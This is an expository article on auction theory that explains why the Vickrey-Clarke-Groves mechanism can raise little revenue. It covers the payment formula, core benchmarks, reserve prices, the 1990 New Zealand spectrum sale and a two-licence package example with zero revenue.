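# Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism can raise little revenue or pay too much

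## How the VCG mechanism sets payments, and what counts as low revenue

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a rule for making a joint decision when only the participants know what the possible outcomes are worth to them. The decision might be who gets which items in an auction, which suppliers a buyer hires, or whether a town builds a bridge. Participants report their values, the mechanism picks the outcome with the greatest total reported value, and each participant pays the loss that its presence causes the others. William Vickrey described the auction version in 1961, Edward Clarke applied the same idea to public goods in 1971, and Theodore Groves generalised it in 1973.

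Economists admire the rule because nobody can gain by misreporting and because it selects the most valuable outcome available. But it can still leave a seller with nothing for goods that bidders value highly, make a buyer pay far more than its suppliers' costs, or require a subsidy for a market or public project. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom ask why a design with such good theoretical properties is so rarely used, and they regard its revenue problem as enough to rule it out for most practical purposes.

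### The setting

The theory assumes that each participant has *private values*, meaning that it knows what every outcome is worth to it and would not change that valuation if it learned its rivals' estimates. A collector who wants a painting for the living room has private values, but an oil company bidding for a tract with an unknown amount of oil does not, because a rival's geological survey could change its estimate of what the tract is worth. The theory also assumes that each participant cares only about its *profit*, the value of what it receives minus what it pays, and has enough money to pay what it bids.

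Ausubel and Milgrom show why that last condition matters with an example in which two licences are auctioned and every bidder has 1.2 billion dollars to spend. Bidder A values one licence at 1 billion and the pair at 2 billion. Bidder B wants a single licence, which it values at 800 million. Bidder C will bid either 1.1 billion for a single licence or nothing, and A does not know which. If A could bid its true values, it would owe 800 million in either case, which is within its budget, but the budget prevents it from bidding 2 billion for the pair. If it bids 1.2 billion for the pair, it must bid less than 400 million for a single licence to win both when C stays out, but more than 800 million to win one when C bids, so no bid is best in both cases.

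A mechanism is *efficient* if it chooses the outcome with the greatest total value to the participants. It is *truthful*, or dominant-strategy incentive-compatible, if reporting one's true value is a best choice whatever the others report. It offers *voluntary participation*, or individual rationality, if no one who reports truthfully ends up worse off than by staying out. Efficiency depends only on who gets what, so an auction that gives a painting to the person who values it most is efficient even if that person pays nothing.

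### What each bidder pays

Finding bidder i's payment means solving the allocation problem twice, once with bidder i and once without. Let W be the greatest total value that the reports allow, and let W₋ᵢ be the greatest total value the others could reach if bidder i were absent. In the chosen outcome bidder i gets something it values at vᵢ, so the others together get W − vᵢ. The payment is what the others could have had minus what they do have:

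pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − (W − vᵢ)

If two bidders bid 10 and 8 for a single item, the higher bidder wins. Without the winner, the other bidder would have received the item, worth 8 to it, instead of nothing, so the winner pays 8 − 0 = 8. The loser pays 10 − 10 = 0 because the winner gets the item whether or not the loser takes part. For a single item, VCG is therefore the second-price sealed-bid auction. Only a *pivotal* participant, one whose report changes the outcome for the others, pays anything.

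Vickrey's original paper also covered auctions of several identical units, assuming that each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. Under the VCG formula, a bidder who wins K units in such an auction pays the sum of the K highest losing bids made by others. For example, if a bidder wins two units and the two highest losing bids made by others are 12 and 11, it pays 23.

Under VCG, two bidders can bid the same amount for one of two identical items and pay very different prices. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, bidder 1 bids 12 for one item and 13 for both, while bidder 2 bids 12 for one and 20 for both. Each wins one item, since 12 + 12 is more than 20. Each pays the amount a second item would have added to the other's bid, so bidder 1 pays 20 − 12 = 8 and bidder 2 pays 13 − 12 = 1.

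Why is it safe to bid truthfully? Suppose the mechanism ends up choosing some outcome x. From the formula, bidder i's profit is

(i's true value for x) + (the others' reported value for x) − W₋ᵢ

W₋ᵢ depends only on the others' reports, so bidder i cannot influence it. Bidder i therefore wants the outcome that maximises the sum of the first two terms, which is the same sum the mechanism maximises when bidder i reports its true values. A false report can only make the mechanism maximise something else. This holds even if the others are untruthful and bidder i knows nothing about them.

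For example, in a single-item auction, a bidder with a value of 10 facing a rival bid of 8 pays 8 whether it bids 9 or 50, and misses out on a profit of 2 if it bids less than 8. If the rival had bid 11, the bidder could have won only by paying 11 for something worth 10.

### Revenue is whatever the bidders' profits leave over

A truthful bidder's profit is vᵢ − pᵢ, and substituting the payment formula gives W − W₋ᵢ. This is the bidder's *marginal contribution*, the total value with the bidder present minus the total value without it. In an auction it cannot be negative, because the mechanism could always give the bidder nothing, so a truthful bidder never loses by participating.

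Now add up over all bidders. Together they receive value W, they keep their marginal contributions as profit, and the seller gets the rest. Maniyar (2026), in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, derives the seller's payoff in this form:

revenue = W − Σ (W − W₋ᵢ)

For one item with bids of 10 and 8, total value is 10. The winner's marginal contribution is 10 − 8 = 2, and the loser's is 10 − 10 = 0. Subtracting both from the total value leaves 8, which matches the payment calculated above. The table shows the same calculation for the two-item case from Ausubel and Milgrom and two examples from Maniyar.

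| Sale | Total value | Marginal contributions | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item; bids of 10 and 8 | 10 | 2, 0 | 8 |
| Two identical items; bids of 12 for one and 13 for both, against 12 for one and 20 for both | 24 | 4, 11 | 9 |
| Two different goods; one buyer values the first at 60, two others value the second at 40 and 30 | 100 | 60, 10, 0 | 30 |
| Three identical licences; two buyers want one each, at 10 and 8 | 18 | 10, 8 | 0 |

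The identity includes no revenue target. The seller receives whatever value is left after the bidders keep their marginal contributions, so revenue depends on how replaceable the bidders are. If the others could do nearly as well without any given bidder, marginal contributions are small and the seller gets most of the value. Bidders who are hard to replace keep most of it themselves. In the third row, nobody competes for the first good, so its buyer pays nothing and all 30 of revenue comes from the second. In the last row, both buyers pay zero because there is a spare licence.

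High values alone do not raise revenue, either. If the winning bid in the first row rises from 10 to 1,000, total value and the winner's marginal contribution both rise by 990, but revenue stays at 8.

### Why no other efficient, truthful rule collects more

The VCG formula leaves some room to charge more while keeping bidders truthful. The truthfulness argument relied only on bidder i being unable to affect W₋ᵢ, so any other quantity that depends only on the others' reports could replace it. The mechanisms this allows are called *Groves mechanisms*, and VCG is one of them. For example, a seller could add an entry fee of 5 to every bidder's payment, and bidders would still have no reason to lie. But a bidder who expects to lose would have a reason not to take part, because they would pay 5 and get nothing.

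Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that when the designer cannot rule out any values in advance, the mechanisms that are both truthful and efficient are exactly the Groves mechanisms. A rule outside that family must therefore give up one of the two properties. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, extended the result to cases where the designer can rule out some values, provided that the remaining ones are "smoothly connected". Roughly, this means that a participant's values can change gradually from any possible case to any other, passing only through possible cases. Every convex set meets this condition. Holmstrom also gave an example where the condition fails and a mechanism outside the Groves family is both truthful and efficient.

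For example, if the highest rival bid for a single item is 8, efficiency requires bidder i to win if its value is above 8 and lose if it is below. A truthful rule must charge the same price for every winning report, since otherwise the bidder would submit whichever one was cheapest. If winning cost 9 more than losing, a bidder with a value of 8.50 would underreport in order to lose. If it cost 7 more, a bidder with a value of 7.50 would overreport in order to win. Winning must therefore cost exactly 8 more than losing. This argument requires values close to 8 to be possible, which the connectedness condition ensures.

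That fixes the difference between what a bidder pays when it wins and when it loses, but not the level of the payments, so the entry fee is still possible. To rule it out, consider a bidder who values everything at zero. Because participation is voluntary, this bidder cannot be made to pay, and if the seller does not pay people to take part, it receives nothing either. Its payment is therefore zero, so the remaining term must equal W₋ᵢ. Thus, if zero values are possible and the set of values is smoothly connected, VCG is the only efficient and truthful mechanism in which losing bidders neither pay nor receive money.

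Truthfulness in this sense is a strong requirement. Under the weaker *Bayesian* requirement, truth need only be a bidder's best choice on average, given its beliefs about the others' values and given that they report truthfully too. *Efficient Mechanism Design* (Krishna and Perry, 1998) proved that this relaxation does not let an efficient mechanism with voluntary participation earn more in expectation, provided that bidders' values are statistically independent and the sets of possible values are convex. Among all such mechanisms that meet even the weaker requirement, a version of VCG collects the highest expected payment from every bidder. *A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms* (Williams, 1999) separately established the underlying equivalence, that any efficient mechanism meeting the Bayesian requirement gives participants the same expected payoffs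 as some Groves mechanism. A designer with further goals therefore needs to search only the Groves mechanisms.

Krishna and Perry's proof starts from the fact that, in any two mechanisms that choose the same outcomes and satisfy the Bayesian requirement, a bidder's expected profit differs by a constant that does not depend on its values. A bidder with zero values earns zero under VCG and must expect to earn at least zero under any such rival mechanism, or it would not take part. The rival therefore leaves every bidder with at least as much expected profit as VCG does, whatever the bidder's values. Since both mechanisms produce the same outcomes, the rival cannot collect more money on average.

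The result also covers auctions with very different payment rules from VCG. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, and bidders bid below their values. If their values are drawn independently from the same distribution, the bidder with the highest value still wins in equilibrium, and average revenue is the same as in the second-price auction. In a single auction, one format may bring in more than the other.

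A seller who knows enough about bidders' values can sometimes charge more than ordinary VCG does without losing efficiency. The version of VCG in Krishna and Perry's theorem measures a bidder's effect on the others by comparing their outcome with what it would be if the bidder were the type most reluctant to take part, rather than if the bidder were absent. The two versions are the same if the bidder might have zero values. But if a seller is certain that its only bidder values a painting at 5 or more, it can charge 5 without risking efficiency, while ordinary VCG charges nothing.

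The seller can raise still more revenue when there are gaps in the set of possible values. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) shows this with two items, A and B. Bidder 1 bids 5 for A, bidder 2 bids 3 for B, and bidder 3 bids 1 for A. Before the bidding, the seller knows that bidder 1 wants exactly one of the items and values it at 4 or more, but not which one. Bidder 1 wins A and bidder 2 wins B.

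- Ordinary VCG charges bidder 1 the 4 that the others could have had without it, minus the 3 that they get, which is 1.
- The reluctant-type version replaces the 4 by the lowest total value consistent with what the seller knows. This is 5, reached when bidder 1 wants B at 4 and bidder 3 takes A. The charge is 5 − 3 = 2.
- A flat price of 4 for whichever item bidder 1 asks for is also truthful, efficient and acceptable to bidder 1, and it collects twice as much again.

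So the ceiling on revenue depends on the seller knowing little about the bidders. A seller who knows a good deal about them could benefit from these refinements, but only if that knowledge is correct. If bidder 1 valued its item at only 3.50, for example, it would refuse the flat price of 4 and the outcome would no longer be efficient.

Without such knowledge, no mechanism that is efficient, truthful and voluntary can raise more revenue than VCG, so a seller who wants more has to give up one of those properties. Maniyar likewise attributes zero revenue to these properties and not to a flaw in how anyone ran the sale.

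### Low compared with what?

A revenue figure is low only relative to something, and writers on VCG use several different yardsticks.

The simplest benchmark is *full value*, the total value W that the winners place on what they get. Sellers cannot normally expect to reach this upper limit, because reaching it would leave the bidders no profit and would require the seller to know their values. Even selling one item for 8 to a bidder who values it at 10 falls short of it.

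A more realistic yardstick is the *revenue-maximising auction*, the one that earns the most on average given the seller's beliefs about bidders' values. Roger Myerson worked it out for a single item in 1981. As Krishna and Perry point out, it is usually inefficient. It typically includes a *reserve price*, a minimum below which the seller keeps the item even if a bidder wants it, and it sometimes favours a bidder who does not have the highest value. In the example with three licences and two buyers, suppose the seller believed each buyer's value was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A price of 5 per licence would sell to each buyer half the time and earn 5 on average, whereas VCG would always earn nothing. But at that price, a buyer with a value of 4 would go without a licence that nobody else wants.

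Ausubel and Milgrom prefer a third benchmark, the *core*. An outcome is in the core if no group containing the seller could do better by leaving and trading among themselves. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023) states this condition in terms of payments: no coalition of bidders is willing to pay more for the items than the winners are paying. The *core minimum* is the smallest total payment that meets the condition. With one item and bids of 10 and 8, a price of 5 is not in the core, because the loser would offer the seller 6. Any price from 8 to 10 is in the core, so the core minimum is 8, which is also the VCG revenue. In practice, an auctioneer has to calculate the core from bids, which may differ from the bidders' true values.

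The argument for this standard is that it matches what competition would produce. Ausubel and Milgrom imagine brokers who compete to hire the seller and the bidders. Each broker keeps the value its group creates, minus the wages it pays. In equilibrium, no broker loses money and none could profit by hiring away a different group. The wages that meet these conditions are exactly the payoffs in the core, so a seller who receives less than the core minimum receives less than a competitive price. VCG revenue never exceeds the core minimum and sometimes falls below it.

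These measures can give opposite results for the same sale. In the three-licence example, full value is 18 and VCG revenue is 0, but the core minimum is also 0 because no excluded bidder would offer the seller more. The core minimum seems the most useful measure for judging the payment rule itself. It takes the efficient outcome as given and requires no assumption about how values are distributed, so it separates revenue lost through the rule from revenue that was unavailable because demand was weak. However, it gives the seller little protection, which is why Maniyar objects to it. A split of 6 each between the seller and the two licence buyers is also in the core, and Maniyar considers it fairer, but an auction that is both efficient and truthful cannot in general produce it.

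When the mechanism buys instead of sells, it picks the cheapest set of offers that does the job and pays each chosen supplier the highest price at which it would still have been chosen. With two suppliers whose costs are 8 and 10, the first gets the contract and receives 10. *VCG Auction Mechanism Cost Expectations and Variances* (2013) calls this price the supplier's threshold. It depends only on the other suppliers' costs, so a supplier has no reason to overstate its own. A supplier's profit is its marginal contribution, which is the total cost without it minus the total cost with it, as *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets* (2018) sets out for power generators. The buyer therefore pays the total cost plus the sum of the marginal contributions. If the job cannot be done without a particular supplier, the formula puts no limit on what that supplier receives.

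The benchmarks are also reversed when the auctioneer is buying. The suppliers' actual cost replaces full value, and the purchasing rule with the lowest expected payment replaces the revenue-maximising auction. The core minimum becomes the core *maximum*, the largest total payment at which no group of suppliers could arrange a better deal with the buyer. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) replaces VCG payments that lie outside the core with payments at this edge of it. A buyer who pays more than the core maximum is paying more than competition among the suppliers would justify.

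When the mechanism handles trade between buyers and sellers, or divides the cost of a public project, the natural standard is *budget balance*, which means that the money coming in equals the money going out. Vickrey warned in 1961 that a marketing agency using his scheme would pay suppliers more than it collected from purchasers.

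## One item and too few rivals: New Zealand's 1990 spectrum sale

VCG can raise very little revenue even when selling a single item, if there is only one serious bidder. This happened in New Zealand in 1990, when the government began selling rights to use the radio spectrum. It invited sealed bids on many lots at once. The highest bidder for each lot won it and paid the second-highest bid, with no reserve price.

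In two results that became famous, one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, takes these figures from McMillan (1994), in *Selling Spectrum Rights*.

The second case appears to be one of three nationwide mobile phone bands listed in *Radio Frequency Tender 2*, Radio Spectrum Management's official record of the sale. AMPS and TACS were analogue phone standards.

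| Band | Winner | Price paid (NZ$) |
|---|---|---|
| AMPS A | Telecom | 11,158,800 |
| TACS A | BellSouth | 25,200,000 |
| TACS B | Telecom | 5,000 |

The two TACS bands were next to each other and almost the same width, yet one cost about 5,000 times as much as the other. The tender raised NZ$36.4 million, nearly all of it from the first two bands. Fourteen television licences in Queenstown brought in NZ$6,542 between them.

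After court action, the government offered the TACS B band again in 1993, with slightly different frequencies. Telecom Australia paid NZ$13 million for it, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *Tender 5 Results*. Because three years had passed, that price doesn't show what a rival would have paid in 1990. But it suggests that the original price reflected a shortage of rival bids rather than a worthless band.

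The auction designer Preston McAfee's slides, *Auction Design for the Real World*, list the sale among examples of design failures and point to the missing reserve price. The economist Martin Cave gives a more favorable account of the second-price design, reporting that people considered it a success apart from unexpectedly low prices in bands with little competition.

### Separate auctions, not a package auction

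New Zealand ran a separate second-price auction for each lot. A full VCG auction would have let bidders bid on packages of lots, and the government would have chosen the best combination. The New Zealand results are therefore evidence about the second-price rule with few bidders, but not about problems that arise only when bidders compete for packages. Rothkopf wrote in 2007 that he knew of no one who had run a general VCG process in real commerce.

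Some of the low prices may have come from selling the lots separately. Suppose there are two identical licences and three bidders who want one each, at values of 10, 8 and 6. Under VCG, the first two bidders win and pay 6 each, for revenue of 12. In separate auctions, a bidder who bids its full value on both licences risks winning two when it needs only one, so each bidder may prefer to bid on just one. If the first bidder picks licence A and the other two pick licence B, A sells for nothing and B sells for 6. If the first two pick A and the third picks B, A sells for 8 and B sells for nothing, even though the second bidder values B more than the third does. Selling the lots separately may therefore also be inefficient.

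Prices in New Zealand's third tender, for 2.3 GHz spectrum, were uneven in the same way. Radio Spectrum Management's *Radio Frequency Tender 3* lists nationwide lots, each 8 MHz wide. Telecom paid NZ$211,000 for one, while Multiband Television paid NZ$45,000 for the lot next to it.

### The price is the strongest losing bid

The government published every bid for the first lot in that tender, which shows how the price was set. New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Tendering* (1990) lists sixteen bids. Broadcast Communications bid NZ$307,700 and Telecom bid NZ$45,000. The other fourteen ranged from NZ$11,000 down to zero, including one of NZ$26 and one of NZ$2.

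Having many bidders does not protect the seller if only one or two of them are serious. Broadcast Communications won and paid NZ$45,000. The price would have fallen to NZ$11,000 if Telecom had stayed out, but would not have changed if the other fourteen bidders had all stayed out.

A first-price auction would not necessarily have collected the gap between the winning bid and the price, because bidders bid less when the winner pays its own bid. Suppose there are two bidders, each with a value equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In a second-price auction, the winner bids 2/3 on average and pays 1/3. In a first-price auction, each bidder's equilibrium bid is half its value, so the winner bids and pays 1/3 on average, which is the same average price as in the second-price auction.

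Rothkopf argues that a government may struggle to explain a large, visible gap between the winning bid and the price, because the gap proves that the sale was uncompetitive. In an ascending auction, nobody learns how much more the winner would have paid. He thinks this political problem could outweigh the others in sales of very valuable public assets.

Because the second-highest bid sets the price, bidders can also gain by suppressing it, and a seller can gain by faking it. In one of Rothkopf's examples, two bidders value an item at 100 and 90, and the first bribes the second to bid only 10. The second bidder gains nothing by breaking the deal, since the first still bids 100 and would win. If the top two bids are instead 15 and 10, a seller who invents a bid of 14 raises the price by 4.

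### What a reserve price or another bidder is worth

Take the same two bidders, with independent values between 0 and 1, and suppose the seller has no use for the item. Without a reserve price, the seller receives the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. With a reserve of 1/2, there are three cases:

- Both values are below 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time. The item does not sell.
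- One value is above 1/2 and the other is below, which happens half the time. The winner pays the reserve of 1/2.
- Both values are above 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time. The winner pays the lower value, which averages 2/3 in this case.

Expected revenue is therefore ½ × ½ + ¼ × ⅔ = 5/12. This is 1/12 more than before, but the bidders' combined expected profit falls from 1/3 to 1/6. The seller gains only half of what the bidders lose, because the item sometimes goes unsold even though a bidder wants it.

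Adding a third bidder instead of setting a reserve raises expected revenue more, to 1/2, and the item always sells. The table gives expected revenue by number of bidders.

| Bidders | No reserve | Reserve of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 17/32 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 49/80 |

The reserve adds the most revenue when there are few bidders. With one bidder it is the only source of revenue, while with four it adds just over 0.01.

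Could some cleverer rule do better than a reserve of 1/2? Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) answers this. Let F(v) be the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and let f(v) be the probability density at v. The bidder's *virtual value* is

v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

The subtracted term reflects the profit the seller must leave to bidders with higher values so that they do not pretend to have this value. Myerson showed that a seller's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner if bidders with the lowest possible value earn no profit. If virtual values rise with values, the seller earns the most by selling the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keeping it if every virtual value is negative.

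When all bidders' values come from the same distribution, the bidder with the highest value also has the highest virtual value. The optimal auction is then a second-price auction with a reserve price set where the virtual value is zero. For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the virtual value is 2v − 1, so the best reserve price is 1/2 however many bidders there are.

Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer compared this optimal auction with simply finding another bidder. In *Auctions versus Negotiations* (1996), they proved that a second-price auction with n + 1 bidders and no reserve earns at least as much on average as the optimal auction with n bidders. The table gives three instances: 1/3 is more than 1/4, 1/2 is more than 5/12, and 3/5 is more than 17/32. In the private-value setting, the theorem assumes that

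- all bidders, including the new one, draw their values independently from the same distribution;
- virtual values rise with values; and
- every bidder values the item at least as much as the seller does.

A short proof uses Myerson's result. A seller with n + 1 bidders could run the optimal auction among the first n and, if the item did not sell, give it to the last bidder for free. This always hands over the item and earns exactly what the optimal auction with n bidders earns. Among all rules that always hand over the item, the one that earns the most gives it to the bidder with the highest virtual value, who also has the highest value. A second-price auction without a reserve does this, so with n + 1 bidders it must earn at least as much as the optimal auction with n.

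These results soften the criticism of VCG considerably when there is only one item. With similar bidders, the revenue-maximising auction keeps the second-price rule and only adds a reserve, and an extra bidder is worth more than the best possible reserve. The New Zealand government's main mistake was therefore to rely on competition that some lots did not attract, with no minimum price to fall back on. (Setting reserves for several items at once is harder, and a later section takes it up.)

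### When the extra bidder is weak or stays away

The Bulow-Klemperer theorem is much less reassuring when bidders differ greatly. Suppose an incumbent phone company values a licence at between 100 and 200, and the only available newcomer values it at between 0 and 10, with every value in each range equally likely. Without a reserve, the newcomer's bid sets the price, which averages 5. A reserve of 100 would earn 100 every time, even without the newcomer. The many tiny bids in New Zealand's third tender came from bidders like this newcomer.

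The theorem also assumes that the extra bidder will take part, but taking part in an auction can be expensive. Suppose each firm must spend 0.1 to find out its value, which is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With two bidders and no reserve, each expects a profit of 1/6 before this cost, so both take part. A third would expect only 1/12, which is less than the cost, so it stays out and the seller earns 1/3. A reserve of 1/2 would now lower the seller's revenue. It would cut the expected profit of each of two bidders to 1/12, so only one would take part, and the seller would earn 1/4.

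Rothkopf's objection goes further, because it applies even when bidders already know their values and bidding costs almost nothing. In his example, bidder 1's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and bidder 2's anywhere from 5 to 10. Bidder 1 is certain to lose when its value is below 5, so bidding truthfully and not bidding at all are then both best choices for it.

If bidder 1 always bids its true value, the seller's expected revenue is 55/12, or about 4.58. If bidder 1 stays out whenever its value is below 5, expected revenue falls to 10/3, or about 3.33. Bidder 1's profit is the same either way, and the 1.25 that the seller loses goes to bidder 2. If bidding has any cost, bidder 1 stays out in every equilibrium when its value is below 5. The truthfulness of VCG does not prevent this, because it gives a bidder no positive reason to submit a bid that is sure to lose.

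Ascending auctions without a reserve have the same weakness, as Rothkopf notes, while first-price sealed bidding does not. He also gives the obvious remedy, which in his example is a reserve of 5. Bidder 2 then always pays at least 5 when it wins, so it no longer matters whether bidder 1 submits bids that cannot win, and expected revenue rises to 35/6 (about 5.83). The reserve loses no efficiency, because bidder 2 is always willing to pay it. Both bidders' virtual values are 2v − 10, so this is also Myerson's optimal auction.

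Rothkopf doubts that a seller would know enough to choose the right reserve, since bidders often know much more about their business than the seller. But the seller does not need to be exactly right. With any reserve from 2.50 to 5, the seller would earn at least 4.58 on average, even if bidder 1 stays out whenever it is sure to lose. Full participation without a reserve would also bring in 4.58. Setting the reserve too high is more dangerous. At 8, the item would go unsold 48% of the time, and expected revenue would be about 4.21.

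Adding a second strong bidder, like bidder 2, would also solve the problem. It would raise expected revenue to about 7.08 without a reserve price, even if bidder 1 stayed away whenever its value was below 5. Another bidder like bidder 1 would help much less, because it too would stay away when it had no chance of winning.

Governments have since faced both sides of this problem. The New Zealand journalist Bill Bennett reported that Australia set a high reserve price for its 4G spectrum auction in 2013 and sold only two-thirds of the available spectrum. Bids fell a billion dollars short of the government's target.

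New Zealand, which had switched to ascending auctions in 1996, sold its own 4G spectrum later in 2013. Radio Spectrum Management's *Auction 12, Cellular management rights in the 700 MHz band* gives the reserve as NZ$22 million for each of nine lots. No bidder could take more than three in the first phase. Two companies bought three lots each and a third bought two, for a total of NZ$176 million, according to Critical Comms' *New Zealand 700 MHz auction leaves one lot unsold* (2013). With demand for only eight of the nine lots, competition did not raise the price above the reserve of NZ$22 million per lot.

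The government then offered the ninth lot on its own, starting from the same reserve price. This time companies competed for it, and Telecom paid NZ$83 million, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Telecom wins final lot of radio spectrum*.

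## Two licences and a bidder who wants both: zero revenue despite competition

The New Zealand lots sold cheaply because few firms bid seriously for them. In a package auction, VCG can raise nothing even when a losing bidder has offered billions. Ausubel and Milgrom show this with two spectrum licences and three bidders, with values in billions of dollars:

- Bidder 1 wants both licences or nothing, and values the pair at 2.
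- Bidder 2 wants only one licence, which it values at 2.
- Bidder 3 also wants only one licence, which it values at 2.

The efficient outcome gives one licence each to bidders 2 and 3, for a total value of 4.

| Bidder | Total value without this bidder | Marginal contribution | Value of what it wins | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

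Revenue is 4 − (0 + 2 + 2) = 0.

A VCG winner pays the lowest bid with which it would still have won, given the other bids. Bidder 3's bid of 2 already matches bidder 1's offer for the pair, so bidder 2 would have won with any positive bid and pays nothing. Bidder 3 pays nothing for the same reason, given bidder 2's bid. The mechanism calculates each winner's price by counting the other winner's full bid towards outbidding bidder 1, although neither winner pays any of its bid.

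The values don't have to be this extreme for the seller to lose money. Suppose bidder 1 offers V for the pair, and the other two offer a and b for one licence each. If neither a nor b exceeds V but their sum does, bidders 2 and 3 win and pay V − b and V − a. Revenue is then 2V − (a + b), which is less than V. With V = 2 and offers of 1.5 each, for example, the seller collects 1, half of what bidder 1 was offering. (The formula also implies that higher winning bids lower revenue, which the next section takes up.)

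Ausubel and Milgrom point out that if the government sold the two licences as a single lot, all three bidders would pay up to 2 for it, so an ascending auction should raise 2. But total value would fall from 4 to 2, because only one of bidders 2 and 3 could get a licence. A seller who knew the values could do better by charging slightly more than 1 per licence. Bidder 1 would then drop out, bidders 2 and 3 would each buy a licence, and revenue would be slightly more than 2 with no loss of efficiency.

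### One change to the losing bidder

Now suppose bidder 1 values each licence at 1, so it still values the pair at 2. If bidder 2 were absent, bidder 3 would take one licence and bidder 1 the other, for a total value of 3. Bidder 2's marginal contribution falls to 4 − 3 = 1, so it pays 1. Bidder 3 also pays 1, and revenue rises from 0 to 2.

Bidder 1 bids 2 for the pair and loses in both versions. In the original version, if one winner dropped out, bidder 1 would have no use for that winner's licence, because the other winner would still hold the second one. The winner therefore pays nothing. In the new version, bidder 1 would pay 1 for the single licence, so the winner has to pay 1.

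Revenue varies smoothly between these two cases. If bidder 1 values the pair at 2 and a single licence at s, with s between 0 and 1, each winner pays s and revenue is 2s. This is 2 − 2s less than bidder 1's offer for the pair, and the difference equals the extra value bidder 1 gets from having the licences together.

### The core and the group that blocks

To define the core formally, let the seller be 0 and the bidders be 1 to n. For any group S that includes the seller, let w(S) be the greatest total value its members could create by trading among themselves. A group without the seller has nothing to trade, so its value is zero. The group of all participants has value W, and the same group without bidder i has value W₋ᵢ.

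A list of profits π₀, π₁, …, πₙ, where π₀ is the seller's revenue, is in the core if it meets two conditions:

- The profits add up to W.
- For every group S, the profits of its members add up to at least w(S).

A group that violates the second condition *blocks* the outcome, because its members could all do better by trading among themselves. With a single seller, the core always contains at least the outcome in which the seller gets everything.

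The table checks every group in the two-licence example that contains the seller.

| Seller and | Value, original version | VCG profits, original version | Value if bidder 1 values each licence at 1 | VCG profits in that version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bidder 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bidder 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bidders 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Bidders 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
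| Bidders 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the original version, the only blocking group is the seller and bidder 1. Together they could create a value of 2, but they get nothing under VCG, so both would gain if bidder 1 bought the pair for 1. No group blocks in the other version.

### Why the seller gets less than in any core outcome

In every core outcome of the original example, bidder 1 earns nothing, because the others can create the full value of 4 without it. The seller and bidder 1 must together get at least 2, so the seller gets at least 2. That leaves at most 2 for bidders 2 and 3 to share. One core outcome gives all of it to bidder 2 and another gives all of it to bidder 3, but VCG gives each of them 2 in the same outcome.

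Ausubel and Milgrom prove that a bidder's VCG profit, W − W₋ᵢ, is the highest profit it can earn in the core. If bidder i got more than this, everyone else would have less than W₋ᵢ in total and could do better without it. But it can get exactly W − W₋ᵢ, for example if the seller gets W₋ᵢ and the other bidders get nothing. A group without bidder i can't block this, because it can create at most W₋ᵢ and the seller already has that much. A group containing both the seller and bidder i already has all of W, so it can't do better either.

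If the VCG outcome is outside the core, the seller earns less than in every core outcome. No bidder gets more in a core outcome than under VCG, and at least one must get less, or the two outcomes would be the same. Since both divide the same total W, the core outcome gives the seller more. If the VCG outcome is in the core, it gives every bidder the most, and the seller the least, of any core outcome.

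The shortfall can be as large as the bidders' values. Multiplying every value in the original example by 100 raises the core minimum from 2 to 200 but leaves VCG revenue at zero. *Core-competitive Auctions* (2015) states more generally that the core minimum can be arbitrarily higher than VCG revenue when items are complements.

### Protection whoever turns up

A seller often knows who might bid but not who will. Ausubel and Milgrom therefore ask when the VCG outcome is in the core for every possible set of participants. The answer is a condition on w called *bidder-submodularity*, which means that a bidder never adds more value to a larger group than to a smaller one contained in it:

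w(S with i) − w(S) ≥ w(T with i) − w(T)

This must hold for every bidder i and all groups S and T that include the seller but not i, with S contained in T. In the original example, bidder 2 adds nothing to the group of the seller and bidder 1, but adds 2 once bidder 3 has joined. If bidder 1 instead values each licence at 1, bidder 2 adds 1 with or without bidder 3.

The condition is sufficient because it ensures that no group S can gain by leaving. If the bidders missing from S join one at a time, each adds at least its marginal contribution, which is the value it would add by joining last. A bidder's marginal contribution is also its VCG profit, so the total value added, W − w(S), is at least the sum of the missing bidders' VCG profits. The members of S receive W minus that sum, so they already have at least w(S).

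The condition is also necessary. If it fails, bidder i adds more value to some set of participants when bidder j is present than when j is absent. VCG gives each bidder its full marginal contribution, so it counts the value that depends on both i and j twice. That leaves the remaining participants with less than they could create on their own, so they block the outcome. In the original example, i and j are bidders 2 and 3, and the remaining participants are the seller and bidder 1.

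VCG revenue can fall below the core minimum only when there are at least three bidders. With two, each could have won its own part of the allocation alone, so neither adds more value when the other is present.

### Substitutes

Sellers rarely know w directly, because it depends on every bidder's values. A condition on each bidder separately is easier to use. The natural condition is that the items are *substitutes*, meaning that raising the price of one item never lowers a bidder's demand for another.

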